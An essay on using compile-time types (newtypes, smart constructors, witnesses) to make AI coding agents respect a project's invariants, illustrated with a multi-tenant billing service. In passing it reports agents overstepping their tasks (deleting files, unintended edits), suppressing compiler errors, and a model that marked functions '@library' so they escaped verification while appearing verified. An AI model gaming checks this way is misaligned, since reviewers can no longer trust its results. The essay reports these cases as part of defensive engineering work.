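# Using compile-time types to constrain AI coding agents

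## Coding agents, invariants and what a compiler checks

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing, compiling and testing a codebase. Agents often write code that works but breaks a rule the project depends on, such as "no invoice is paid before it is approved". Programmers call a rule that must hold wherever the program runs an invariant. One way to protect an invariant is to build it into the program's types, the labels a compiler uses to tell one kind of value from another. Code that breaks the rule then fails to compile, and the agent gets an error message. Human programmers used these techniques before coding agents existed.

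### How an agent works, and how it loses a rule

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent, works. The agent program combines the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a user asks for a fix to an error in main.py, and the agent reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests.

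The model uses only what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. So a project's rule can influence a line of code only if the rule, or code that reveals it, is in the prompt when the model writes that line. The rule may be missing for several reasons.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can handle in one call. Files, test logs and the model's own replies all count towards the limit, and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the window fills up, the agent compacts the history, usually by having the model write a summary that replaces the original. Larger windows only postpone this. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, offers models with a million-token window and notes that compaction works the same way at that size. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising the full record of an 800,000-token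 session afresh would cost about $13 and take more than 26 minutes for every query. Agents therefore keep working from the summary, and later summarise that too.

The model no longer receives anything the summary omits. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and afterwards asked which items were on it; the answers were close to random guesses. This test is harsher than ordinary work, where a project has dozens of rules rather than thousands, but users complain of similar losses. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes user reports of agents that stop following standing instructions after compaction, redo finished work and revive approaches the user had already rejected.

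A new session starts with an empty context window. To carry knowledge over, developers write an instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start. Claude Code also keeps its own notes. But according to Anthropic, a CLAUDE.md file in a subdirectory loads only once the agent opens another file there. An agent writing an invoice query in the reporting folder may therefore never see the rules in the billing folder.

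Many rules are not in any instruction file. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,300 instruction files in which 62.3% covered build and run commands but only 14.5% covered security. An agent could still work out an unwritten rule from the surrounding code if it read that code. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that overstep their tasks, found that they tend to complete functions without inspecting the other files involved and to delete files without checking what imports them.

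### How well agents follow written rules

Voria and colleagues studied whether coding agents in real projects follow rules from an instruction file included in the prompt. They collected 621 versions of instruction files from public repositories, extracted the rules that can be checked by looking at changed files, and had a language model write a checking script for each. They could test 2,053 rules against commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex.

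The average rule held in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but few rules were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time and 37.3% of them never. This split is partly because the median rule applied to only three commits, but it persists among rules with five or more. Errors in the scripts are a bigger concern, since only 71.3% of the 94 scripts the researchers inspected implemented the rule correctly. The errors skew the results in both directions, so the broad pattern deserves more trust than the exact percentages. Rules about architecture, perhaps the closest to invariants, did worse than most, with an average of 38.2%, but there were only 40 of them and the gap may be chance.

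Controlled experiments avoid the script problem by using a rule simple enough for a program to check exactly. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) told agents to put a marker comment inside every Python function they added or changed. They phrased the instruction in four ways and ran each version three times on 86 tasks. Claude Opus 5 marked every relevant function in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the wording. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 17% to 72% of sessions, and two open-weight models did so in fewer than 21% with every wording.

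Wherever wording made a difference, the conditional version ("If you add or modify a Python function...") did worse than a plain order. Tsuchida and colleagues suspect that the model must also judge whether the condition applies, which gives it another chance to miss the rule. If they are right, this could be a problem for invariants, since many are inherently conditional, such as "if nobody has approved the invoice, do not pay it."

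McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a similar marker in 1,650 Claude Code sessions and varied the instruction file. The file's length, from 25 to 500 lines, had no detectable effect, and between 60% and 68% of functions complied at every size. Anthropic advises developers to stay under 200 lines because, it says, longer files reduce adherence. The task mattered far more than length, with compliance at 71.3% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session, a pattern McMillan noticed during the analysis and had not set out to test.

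A rule requiring a marker comment is an odd substitute for an invariant. It is easier to follow because the agent doesn't have to understand anything. But nothing in the surrounding code indicates that the comment is needed, and an agent might take more care over a rule about money.

Real projects also have many rules at once, and *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests that case. The benchmark has 100 programming tasks, each with about seven rounds of user requests and about 13 constraints per round. The best of 11 models, GLM-5.2, satisfied 80.4% of the constraints, but it satisfied all the constraints of a round only 12.7% of the time. That second figure fell from 27.6% in the first two rounds to 2.6% in the ninth and tenth. The number of constraints explains most of the gap between 80.4% and 12.7%. If each of 13 rules held independently with probability 0.804, all of them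 would hold with probability 0.804¹³, or about 6%. A small failure rate per rule is therefore not reassuring when a single breach can expose a customer's data. Wen and colleagues did find that compliance held up better over time for rules in an instruction file than for rules in the user's messages, so it is still worth writing rules there.

These four studies show that agents miss a good share of written rules, including agents that use quite recent models. None of the studies also expressed the same rule as a type for comparison, so they don't show how much a compiler would help.

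### What a type checker does

A type describes a kind of value, such as `string` for text, `number` for a number, or `Invoice` for a record with certain fields. A function's signature lists the types of its inputs and result. The type checker, which is part of the compiler in most typed languages, reads the source code without running it. It works out the type of every expression from the types of its parts, and at every function call it compares the types of the inputs with those in the signature. If they are incompatible, it reports an error with the file and line number.

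Type checking happens at compile time, before the program handles any data, while a test runs the program on particular inputs. The type checker covers every path through the code it examines, including paths that no test reaches, but it checks only what kind of value is used. It accepts both 0.12 and 0.13 as numbers, so it can't detect that an invoice uses the wrong one.

Languages differ in how they decide whether two types are the same. Under nominal typing, which Rust, Java and C# use for the types that programmers declare, the declaration counts. Two types with identical contents remain different types:

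```rust
struct TenantId(String);
struct UserId(String);

fn list_invoices(tenant: TenantId) { /* ... */ }

list_invoices(UserId("42".to_string()));
// error: expected `TenantId`, found `UserId`
```

Under structural typing, which TypeScript uses, the contents count. If a value has the right fields with the right types, it fits, whatever name the programmer gave its type:

```ts
type TenantId = { value: string };
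type UserId = { value: string };

function listInvoices(tenant: TenantId) { /* ... */ }

const user: UserId = { value: "42" };
listInvoices(user); // compiles
```

Structural typing is convenient when two libraries describe the same data under different names, but a nuisance when two types have the same structure and must not be used interchangeably.

Distinct types alone do not guarantee that a value is a good one, since any code might create it. For that a programmer needs a private constructor. A constructor is the piece of code that creates a value of a type, and a language can restrict its use to one module, meaning one file or other enclosed unit of code. Everyone else has to ask a public function in that module for a value, and the function can refuse:

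```rust
mod discount {
    pub struct Percent(u8); // the field is private

    impl Percent {
        pub fn new(n: u8) -> Option<Percent> {
            if n <= 100 { Some(Percent(n)) } else { None }
        }
    }
}
```

Outside the module `discount`, the expression `Percent(250)` does not compile. Code there can get a `Percent` only by calling `Percent::new`, which returns nothing for numbers above 100. A function that takes a `Percent` therefore doesn't need to check the range again, because any `Percent` it receives has already passed the check. In TypeScript, the class must have a private field as well as a private constructor, because otherwise an ordinary object with the same public fields would still fit the class.

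### A rule in a prompt and a rule in a type

A rule in a prompt influences the model before it writes the code, which makes compliant code more likely but does not guarantee it. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude treats CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration". It recommends that developers who want to block an action regardless of what Claude decides use a hook, a script that runs before the agent's tool call.

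The type checker applies a rule in a type after the agent writes the code. If the agent has forgotten the rule, or never knew it, and passes a user ID where a function requires a tenant ID, the build fails. The agent program then adds the error message to the prompt, so the next call to the model includes the faulty line and the expected type. The rule still applies after compaction or in a new session, because it is in the source code and is checked on every build.

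*Vibe Coding, QWERTY, and US Healthcare* (Bingmann, 2026) compares a function that takes a record with named, typed fields to one that takes a map from strings to values of any type. Both accept the same data, but only the record is a contract that an agent can read and a compiler can check. *Mechanical constraints for agents*, a practitioner's post, ranks constraints from least to most reliable: prose documentation, rule files, lint rules (automatic checks for forbidden patterns in source code), and, at the top, compiler errors and structural tests. Both pieces are opinions based on experience with agents, not on measurements.

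The post overstates its point in calling a compiler error "impossible to ignore". An agent can sometimes turn the check off with an escape hatch, such as a comment that suppresses the error. The build also has to include the check, and some common tools turn TypeScript into runnable JavaScript by deleting the types without checking them. Finally, a type protects only the properties it encodes. If the function that is supposed to verify a membership always succeeds, the program still compiles, but the invariant is no longer enforced.

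Some evidence suggests that a function's signature is a good place for a rule. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59% of cases, while changes to signatures stayed below 5% almost everywhere. A requirement in the parameter list is therefore in code that agents tended to leave alone, at least in that benchmark.

Constraints can also make an agent's work harder. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents passed, on average, 27 percentage points fewer tests when the task had more structural requirements, such as prescribed layers or ways of accessing the data. Those requirements were part of the task rather than types, so the figure does not apply directly to types, but it is still a reason to save them for rules that are worth the effort.

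### A billing service with five rules

A single example is enough to compare the techniques. Imagine a billing service that many customer organisations share. Each organisation is a tenant, with its own users and its own invoices from suppliers. The service pays some invoices by bank transfer and others by card. A card payment takes two steps: the service first reserves the amount, and later either captures it, which takes the money, or releases it, which gives up the claim. The project has five rules:

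1. A tenant id is not a user id.
2. Only a member of a tenant may read that tenant's invoices.
3. Someone must approve an invoice before the service pays it.
4. The service must capture or release every reserved payment, exactly once.
5. One existing function, `roundAmount`, does all the rounding of amounts.

In a first version every id is a string and every amount is a number:

```ts
type Invoice = { id: string; tenantId: string; status: string; total: number };

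declare function isMember(userId: string, tenantId: string): boolean;
declare function listInvoices(tenantId: string): Invoice[];
declare function payInvoice(invoiceId: string): void;
declare function reservePayment(invoiceId: string, amount: number): string;
declare function capturePayment(reservationId: string): void;
declare function releasePayment(reservationId: string): void;
declare function roundAmount(amount: number): number;
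```

An agent can break all five rules in a few lines, and the compiler accepts every one of them:

```ts
// Rule 1: a user id in place of a tenant id
const mine = listInvoices(user.id);

// Rule 2: the tenant id comes from the web address, with no call to isMember
const visible = listInvoices(request.params.tenantId);

// Rule 3: no look at invoice.status
payInvoice(invoice.id);

// Rule 4: if sendReceipt fails, the reservation stays open
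const reservationId = reservePayment(invoice.id, invoice.total);
sendReceipt(invoice);
capturePayment(reservationId);

// Rule 5: a second way of rounding
const fee = Math.round(invoice.total * 0.025 * 100) / 100;
```

With the wrong id, `listInvoices` will often return an empty list, which looks like a customer without invoices. But if the service numbers both users and tenants from 1 upwards, user 42 sees the invoices of tenant 42. The missing membership check is worse, because any logged-in user can change the id in the web address and read another organisation's invoices. The agent can't tell from the signature of `listInvoices` that a membership check should come first.

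The payment without approval is an ordering error. The service has a status field, but `payInvoice` takes only an id and works the same for a draft as for an approved invoice. In the card payment, the agent remembered to capture the money, so the fault appears only when `sendReceipt` fails between the reservation and the capture. The customer's money then stays on hold, and no later line releases it. The agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake by wrapping these lines in retry code, which may reserve or capture the same payment twice.

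The rounding error is the smallest and probably the hardest to spot. Suppose `roundAmount` rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent, as some accounting rules require. A fee of 2.5% on $5.00 is 12.5 cents. `roundAmount` rounds this to 12 cents, but the agent's own formula rounds it to 13. An agent that never opened the file with `roundAmount` has no evidence that its formula is wrong.

Tests might not catch any of this. All five faulty pieces of code pass a typical small test, which has one tenant and one user, both with the id "1", an invoice that is already approved, a receipt that sends successfully and a total of $100.00.

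## Giving each domain value its own type

Rule 1 of the billing service, that a tenant id is not a user id, needs only the simplest technique. Suppose the service also has a function that records which user should approve an invoice:

```ts
declare function assignApprover(tenantId: string, userId: string, invoiceId: string): void;
```

When a function takes three ids as strings, a caller can pass them in six different orders. The compiler accepts all six, though only one is correct. It also accepts calls that use the same id twice. If each id has its own type, only the correct call compiles.

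Mistakes like this get past tests and reach production. *new type and production outages* (2024) describes one at Google around 2010. The company's file systems limited each user's disk space in bytes and number of files, and the code set both quotas with a function like `set_quota(user, bytes, files)`. One call passed the quotas in the wrong order. The tests missed it, and according to the post, people often write the same placeholder for both arguments, as in `set_quota("foo", 100, 100)`. As soon as the code reached its first trial deployment, users with plenty of space began to receive out-of-quota alerts. Swapping the arguments would have fixed that call, but the team went further and created two types, `BytesQuota` and `FilesQuota`, which it used throughout the program.

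### Newtypes in three languages

A newtype is a distinct type wrapped around an existing one, like the Rust types `TenantId` and `UserId` from the example of nominal typing. `assignApprover` needs a third, for invoice ids:

```rust
pub struct TenantId(String);
pub struct UserId(String);
pub struct InvoiceId(String);

fn assign_approver(tenant: TenantId, user: UserId, invoice: InvoiceId) { /* ... */ }

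assign_approver(user, tenant, invoice);
// error: expected `TenantId`, found `UserId`
```

A Rust newtype doesn't inherit the operations of the type it wraps. Google's *Newtype Pattern*, a page from the company's Rust course, points out that code can't even compare two `UserId` values until the programmer allows it. This is partly an advantage, since it makes sense to compare user ids but not to add them. However, the programmer has to write extra code for every operation the project does want, which Rust Unofficial's *Newtype* lists as the pattern's disadvantage. The wrapper adds no run-time overhead.

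Under TypeScript's structural typing, newtypes need a trick. A branded type is a plain type with a tag that exists only for the type checker:

```ts
type TenantId = string & { readonly __brand: "TenantId" };
type UserId = string & { readonly __brand: "UserId" };

const tenant = "42" as TenantId;
```

The `&` means that a `TenantId` must be a string that also has a field `__brand` with the value "TenantId". No real string has such a field, so the last line uses a cast to make the compiler treat the string as a `TenantId` without checking it. The compiler removes all types when it produces JavaScript, so the id is an ordinary string at run time.

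Python's standard library provides `NewType` for the same purpose:

```python
from typing import NewType

TenantId = NewType("TenantId", str)
UserId = NewType("UserId", str)

def list_invoices(tenant: TenantId) -> list[Invoice]: ...

list_invoices("42")            # the type checker reports an error
list_invoices(UserId("42"))    # and here
list_invoices(TenantId("42"))  # accepted
```

According to *Type aliases*, a chapter of Python's typing specification, `TenantId("42")` returns its argument unchanged at runtime. Python does not enforce the annotations, so all three calls run unless the project uses a separate type checker, such as mypy, and acts on its errors.

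| | Rust newtype | TypeScript branded type | Python `NewType` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a plain string serve as a tenant id? | No | No | No |
| Can a tenant id serve as a plain string? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What does the checking? | The compiler | The type checker, if the build runs it | A separate type checker, if the project runs one |
| Cost at run time | None | None | One function call per id |
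| Can a project hide the constructor? | Yes | No, any code can cast | No, any code can call `TenantId(...)` |

The second row matters when a project adopts the new types gradually. In TypeScript and Python, a function that still takes a plain string accepts every kind of id, so the new types protect only functions whose signatures use them.

Newtypes also can't help when two parameters rightly have the same type, as in a function that moves an invoice from one tenant to another. Google's *Semantic Confusion*, from the same Rust course, suggests passing a record with named fields here. The compiler still accepts `from: newTenant, to: oldTenant`, but a reviewer can see the mistake without looking up the function.

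The more precise signature might help even before the compiler runs, because it shows the model which id goes where. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) makes this argument about the design of Bosque, a language in which programmers can declare a string's permitted contents as part of its type, but doesn't support it with measurements.

### Checking once, at the edge

A newtype keeps tenant ids and user ids apart, but it doesn't ensure that a `TenantId` contains a sensible id. It could be empty, or it could be a user id that somebody wrapped in the wrong type. The remedy is the same as for `Percent`: a private field and a public function that checks the input, which programmers call a smart constructor. Suppose every tenant id consists of "ten_" and eight digits:

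```rust
mod ids {
    pub struct TenantId(String); // the field is private

    impl TenantId {
        pub fn parse(raw: &str) -> Result<TenantId, String> {
            match raw.strip_prefix("ten_") {
                Some(rest) if rest.len() == 8
                    && rest.chars().all(|c| c.is_ascii_digit()) =>
                    Ok(TenantId(raw.to_string())),
                _ => Err(format!("not a tenant id: {raw}")),
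            }
        }
    }
}
```

The code that handles a web request calls `TenantId::parse` on the text from the URL and must handle any error there. Functions deeper in the program take a `TenantId` and don't need to check it again.

King's *Parse, don't validate* (2019) gave this style its slogan. King distinguishes a validator, which checks a value and returns nothing useful, from a parser, which checks the value and returns it as a more precise type that preserves the result of the check. King's main example, in Haskell, is a program that reads a list of configuration directories, stops if the list is empty, and later uses the first directory for its cache. If the reading function returns an ordinary list, the later code must still handle an empty one, although the check has already ruled that out. If somebody removes the check, the program still compiles, but an empty list can now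 reach the later code.

King's version returns a `NonEmpty` list, which always has at least one element because the type stores the first element separately from the rest. Anyone who removes the check can no longer produce a `NonEmpty` list and has to change the function's return type. The code that uses the first directory then stops compiling. This helps with a coding agent, which may rewrite the function without knowing why the check was there.

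The same approach works for a check that callers tend to forget. King describes a function that looks for duplicate keys in a list and returns nothing. If a caller leaves it out, the program still compiles. King instead has the function return a map, which can't contain duplicate keys, and makes the next step accept only a map. The caller then needs the result of the check to continue.

King recommends parsing data where it enters the system, before the program acts on any of it. Security researchers call the alternative shotgun parsing, in which checks are scattered through the code that processes the data. A billing service that checks each invoice in an uploaded file just before paying it might pay sixty before finding that the sixty-first is malformed. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) asserts that AI models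 "love" shotgun parsing and patch edge cases as they appear, until some path misses a check. The lecture offers no data on how often this happens.

The `parse` function above can tell a tenant id from a user id only because the ids have different prefixes. If the ids were plain numbers, it couldn't tell whether "42" was a tenant id or a user id. In that case, the project could let only the code that reads the tenants table create a `TenantId`. A valid tenant id still doesn't prove that the current user belongs to that tenant. Proving that requires a witness, a value that only the membership check can create.

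### Why a wrapper alone adds little

A year after the first essay, King saw Haskell programmers wrapping values in newtypes and calling the result type safety. In *Names are not type safety*, King (2020) objects that a wrapper anyone can create and open is just a label. In a codebase King worked on, for example, the type `ArgumentName` wrapped an ordinary name, but all the code that used it unwrapped the name immediately, so the type prevented no mistakes. King writes that making programmers take a few extra steps does not help, because they will do so "without a second thought".

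If the compiler reports that it expected a `TenantId` and found a `String`, the shortest repair available to a coding agent is to wrap the string in `TenantId(...)`. The code then compiles even if the string is a user id.

Open wrappers are still useful despite this objection. King accepts that separate types for quantities such as distances and durations help programmers avoid adding one to the other. With open wrappers, the compiler still catches the swapped arguments in `assignApprover`, as long as the program gave each id the right type when creating it. *Friendly Little Wrapper Types* adds that the explicit conversion creates friction, which can catch a reviewer's attention. Reviewers can also search a codebase for every place that creates a `TenantId`, which they can't do if tenant ids are plain strings.

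King's stronger remedy is to hide the constructor, as in the module `ids` above. The quick repair then also fails outside the module. *The Newtype Pattern in Rust* (2020) shows the compiler error for a similar type, "tuple struct constructor `PhoneNumber` is private". The agent has to call the smart constructor or edit the module, and a reviewer can easily notice an edit to that module.

Even so, King considers a hidden constructor second best. To represent the whole numbers from 1 to 5, a programmer can wrap an integer and check its range in a smart constructor, or declare an enumeration, a type that lists its five possible values. With the enumeration, the compiler can verify that a function turning the number into "first", "second" and so on covers every case. The wrapper holds an ordinary integer, so the compiler can't verify this, and the programmer must add a branch for impossible values.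 If somebody later adds a sixth value, the function for the enumeration stops compiling, while the one for the wrapper compiles and fails at run time.

The invoice status in the billing service is a good candidate for an enumeration. With the TypeScript type `"draft" | "approved" | "paid"`, the compiler rejects a misspelling such as `"aproved"`, which a plain string would allow. Tenant ids need a wrapper type instead, because nobody can list them all in advance.

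The wrapper's guarantee depends on the trusted module, the code allowed to construct the protected values. King advises keeping that module small, documenting its invariants and auditing every change to it. She also warns that constant changes in application code tend to weaken such boundaries. Agents that change code faster than people do would presumably make this worse.

### Where unchecked values get in

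A private constructor does not block every way to create an unchecked value. The easiest one to overlook is automatic deserialisation, in which a library turns incoming text such as JSON into typed values. In Rust, the line `#[derive(Deserialize)]` above a type generates code that fills the private field directly, without calling `parse`. King found the same weakness in Haskell, where adding one word to a wrapper version of `NonEmpty` lets any caller turn the text "NonEmpty []" into an empty list of that type.

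CosmWasm, a framework for programs that run on a blockchain, once had a wrapper called `HumanAddr` for addresses. Secret Network, a blockchain that uses the framework, told developers in its upgrade notes that `HumanAddr` was "just a marker type" and had never added significant safety over a string, which is King's objection almost word for word. CosmWasm's replacement, `Addr`, represents a validated address. But programs can also create an `Addr` by deserialising JSON, which skips validation, so *Struct Addr*, the type's reference page, warns developers not to use `Addr` in messages from users.

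A former CosmWasm maintainer discusses the decision in SoftwareMill's *Mastering Rust Patterns vol. 1*. One reason was speed, since blockchain programs constantly store and reload addresses. The maintainer knows of no critical bug that resulted, but recalls testing time wasted on configuration mistakes that an early check would have caught. Experienced CosmWasm developers know not to put an `Addr` in a message type. So the type relies on a convention, and an agent that has never read the convention can break it without a compiler error.

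The repair is to make deserialisation go through the smart constructor. With serde, the usual Rust library for this job, it takes one more line:

```rust
#[derive(Deserialize)]
#[serde(try_from = "String")]
pub struct TenantId(String);
```

The programmer must also write a conversion from `String` to `TenantId` that calls `parse` and can fail. The Rust library nutype generates newtypes whose checks also run during deserialisation.

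Conversions that always succeed also let unchecked values in. If a project declares that any `String` converts to a `TenantId`, a caller can write `.into()` after a string and the compiler inserts the conversion. This skips the check and removes the visible `TenantId(...)` that might have alerted a reviewer. SoftwareMill recommends allowing the conversion from the wrapper to the string but not the reverse. Its rule of thumb is to use a newtype only if nobody needs to create it directly from the raw value. A wrapper for the red, green and blue parts of a colour fails that test, because every number from 0 to 255 is valid and the wrapper would only give callers more to type. The rule seems too strict for ids whose constructor checks nothing, since even a wrapper that anyone can create from a raw value catches swapped arguments.

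In TypeScript, casts such as `"42" as TenantId` bypass the constructor. Unwrapping too early also loses the protection. If the request handler parses a `TenantId`, extracts the string and passes that on, every function below it takes strings again, and the strings can be mixed up. The post about the quota outage recommends keeping the domain types in private functions as well, and converting to the underlying type only when calling an external interface, which in the billing service would be the database query.

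### Evidence from AI-written code

Some companies report that these types work well with agents. In *Type Safety at Scale*, Romano and Park describe a codebase that receives 500 proposed changes a day from AI agents. They write that after they enforced branded types, bugs involving the wrong type of id "dropped to near zero" and agents' code passed the type checker on the first attempt more often. They give no counts from before or after, and no comparison with similar code that lacked the types. The drop in bugs is plausible because the compiler rejects these mistakes, but the report is uncontrolled and comes from the people who built the system.

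An experiment comes closer to a test. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025), in *TypePilot*, studied whether language models write safer code when prompted to use the type system of Scala, a statically typed language. TypePilot is a pipeline of three steps:

1. A model writes code for a task from an ordinary prompt.
2. A second instance of the model receives the task and the code, and lists possible vulnerabilities without writing any code.
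3. A third instance receives all of this and improves the code by using Scala's types to address the vulnerabilities.

Sternfeld and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods that each used a single prompt. The baseline was an ordinary prompt, while "robust prompting" added an instruction to pay attention to safety and to use the type system where needed. They name six open models and report detailed results for three that specialise in code: Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. All three date from before 2025 and are far weaker than current coding agents.

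There were nine small tasks. Four concerned input constraints, such as computing an average age or multiplying matrices, and the researchers checked by hand whether the code coped with cases like negative ages and empty matrices. The other five concerned injection, in which an attacker hides commands or markup in an input such as a name or a filename. Counting the edge cases separately from correctness on ordinary input gives these results:

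| | Baseline | Robust prompting | TypePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edge cases handled, out of 10** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| CodeLlama | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Programs fully safe from injection, out of 5** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| CodeLlama | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The pipeline handled 22 of 30 edge cases, compared with 6 for the baseline and 10 for robust prompting. In the injection tasks, it produced 14 fully safe programs out of 15, compared with 1 for the baseline and 6 for robust prompting. Some of these successes came from code with other faults. Three of CodeLlama's six edge cases belong to a matrix function that gave wrong results on ordinary input, and one of the 14 safe programs failed the check for correctness and compilation.

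In the average-age task, Qwen2.5-Coder's baseline function took a list of integers, accepted negative ages and returned 0.0 for an empty list. The TypePilot version defined an `Age` type with a smart constructor that accepts only values from 0 to 120. Its function took a list of `Age` values and returned an optional number, so callers must handle the case where there is no average.

The constructor still tests for a negative age at run time. The compiler makes callers pass `Age` values instead of integers. An `if` statement at the start of the function could have passed the same manual check, so the scores do not separate the benefit of types from the benefit of validating input at all.

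In a second example, a function that searches for files, the TypePilot version defines a type `Filename` and a factory function that rejects unusual characters. Sternfeld and colleagues write that this eliminates a whole class of vulnerabilities by design, but the constructor is public, so any caller can write `new Filename(...)` with an unchecked string. The baseline version may also be safer than they assume. It passes the filename to the search program as a separate argument, not through a command shell, so special characters in the name would not start another command.

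It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from types. Robust prompting already asked the models to use them. TypePilot added a review of the finished code and a second attempt with a list of specific problems. A fair test of the types would need another group in which the model gets the same list but can fix the code by any method. TypePilot did better than Self-Planning, in which the model plans the task with security in mind before writing code, but Self-Planning also lacks a review of the finished code.

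The models in this experiment also wrote the types themselves. The experiment did not test how agents work with types that people define, as they would have to with `TenantId` in the billing service.

Sternfeld and colleagues had first tried Stainless, a more ambitious tool that attempts to prove that Scala code meets stated conditions. They asked the models for three simple programs, such as one that computes factorials, together with the conditions to prove. None of the models could consistently produce code that compiled. They made syntax errors and used ordinary Scala features that Stainless does not support, perhaps because their training data contained little Stainless code. Given the age of the models, these failures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. One factorial program did compile and looked verified, but the model had marked its main functions with `@library`, an annotation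 that excludes them from verification.

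## Witnesses: values that only the proper path can produce

Rule 2 of the billing service, that only members of a tenant may read its invoices, needs a witness that only the membership check can create:

```rust
mod access {
    pub struct TenantAccess {
        user: UserId,      // both fields are private
        tenant: TenantId,
    }

    pub fn check_access(user: &UserId, tenant: &TenantId) -> Option<TenantAccess> {
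        if is_member(user, tenant) {
            Some(TenantAccess { user: user.clone(), tenant: tenant.clone() })
        } else {
            None
        }
    }
}

pub fn list_invoices(_access: &TenantAccess, tenant: &TenantId) -> Vec<Invoice> { /* ... */ }
```

`check_access` looks up the membership in the database and returns a `TenantAccess` for members and nothing for anyone else. Because the fields are private, code outside the `access` module can't build a `TenantAccess`. The body of `list_invoices` never uses its new first parameter, but every caller must supply it.

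### An agent forgets the check

Suppose a developer asks an agent for an endpoint, an address where the service answers web requests, that exports a tenant's invoices as a spreadsheet. The agent reads the spreadsheet code, never opens the module `access`, and writes this:

```rust
fn export_invoices(request: &Request) -> Result<Spreadsheet, Error> {
    let tenant = TenantId::parse(request.param("tenant"))?;
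    let invoices = list_invoices(&tenant);
    Ok(to_spreadsheet(invoices))
}
```

In the first version of the service, this mistake compiled. Now the build fails:

```text
error[E0061]: this function takes 2 arguments but 1 argument was supplied
    let invoices = list_invoices(&tenant);
                   ^^^^^^^^^^^^^ ------- argument #1 of type `&TenantAccess` is missing
```

The message gives the missing type, though not the rule behind it. If the agent searches the codebase for `TenantAccess`, it finds `check_access`, whose signature shows that it needs a user and a tenant. The likely repair adds one line and changes another:

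```rust
let access = check_access(&request.user, &tenant).ok_or(Error::Forbidden)?;
let invoices = list_invoices(&access, &tenant);
```

`check_access` may return nothing, so the agent also has to decide what happens when the user is not a member. Even if it just calls `unwrap()`, the request crashes without revealing any invoices.

The compiler does not check that the user id belongs to the person who is logged in. If an agent writes code that also takes the user id from the web address, that code can get a valid witness for somebody else. To prevent this, the login code can create its own witness, say `LoggedInUser`, and `check_access` can require that instead of a plain `UserId`.

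With a witness, the program checks membership once per request and passes the result to the functions that read the tenant's data. Putting the check inside `list_invoices` would be simpler and just as safe for that one function. But a billing service has dozens of such functions, and each would have to repeat the check, query the database again and handle a refusal.

### Two conditions, and the link to proofs

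Crichton, in *Witnesses*, explains the pattern with a website that has a panel for administrators. In the naive version, a comment above the function that draws the panel tells programmers to call it only for an administrator, and one of the two callers forgets. In the better version, the function requires an `Admin` value, which only the method `try_admin` can create. The pattern rests on two conditions:

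1. Only the check can create the witness.
2. Code that relies on the property takes the witness as an input.

An agent that can query the database directly can accidentally break the second condition by writing a function that reads the invoices table without requiring a witness. The project therefore also has to hide the database connection, so that the only public ways to read invoices are guarded operations, which are functions whose signatures require the witness.

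Some web frameworks build in part of this. In Rocket, a framework for Rust, a handler (the function that answers a request) can list "request guards" among its parameters. Each guard is a type with a validation policy, which Rocket runs before it calls the handler. An agent can still forget to list the guard, but if the handler calls `list_invoices` and the guard is the only source of the `TenantAccess` that function requires, the omission causes a compile error.

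The word "witness" comes from proof theory. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a type corresponds to a statement, and a value of that type corresponds to a proof of it. `TenantAccess` then stands for the statement "the program found this user to be a member of this tenant". A function that takes a `TenantAccess` and returns a list of invoices can be called only with a proof of that statement.

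The comparison is limited because a proof checker verifies each step of a proof, whereas the Rust compiler doesn't check what `is_member` does. Kiselyov and Shan (2006) accept this limitation in *Lightweight static capabilities* so that programmers can define their own safety conditions. The type system treats each condition as a meaningless label and only ensures that the label passes from the code that issues it to the code that needs it.

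### The right witness with the wrong tenant

The version of `list_invoices` above has a flaw. Suppose a user belongs to tenant A, and an agent writes a page that compares A's spending with that of its subsidiary, tenant B:

```rust
let access = check_access(&request.user, &tenant_a).ok_or(Error::Forbidden)?;
let ours = list_invoices(&access, &tenant_a);
let theirs = list_invoices(&access, &tenant_b); // compiles
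```

The program never checks whether the user may read B's invoices. The witness shows access to some tenant, but its type doesn't tie it to the id in the next argument. This mistake is harder to notice in review than a missing check, because there is a check a few lines up.

The easiest repair is to drop the separate id and read it from the witness:

```rust
pub fn list_invoices(access: &TenantAccess) -> Vec<Invoice> {
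    query_invoices(access.tenant())
}
```

The public method `tenant()` returns the id that `check_access` stored. Callers can no longer supply a different id, so the agent needs a second witness to read B's invoices.

A function that takes another id along with the witness must use both in its query. For example, `read_invoice(access, invoice_id)` must look for an invoice that has this id and belongs to the tenant in the witness. If the query filters only on the invoice id, a member of tenant A can read tenant B's invoices one at a time. The compiler can't detect this mistake if the query is a string.

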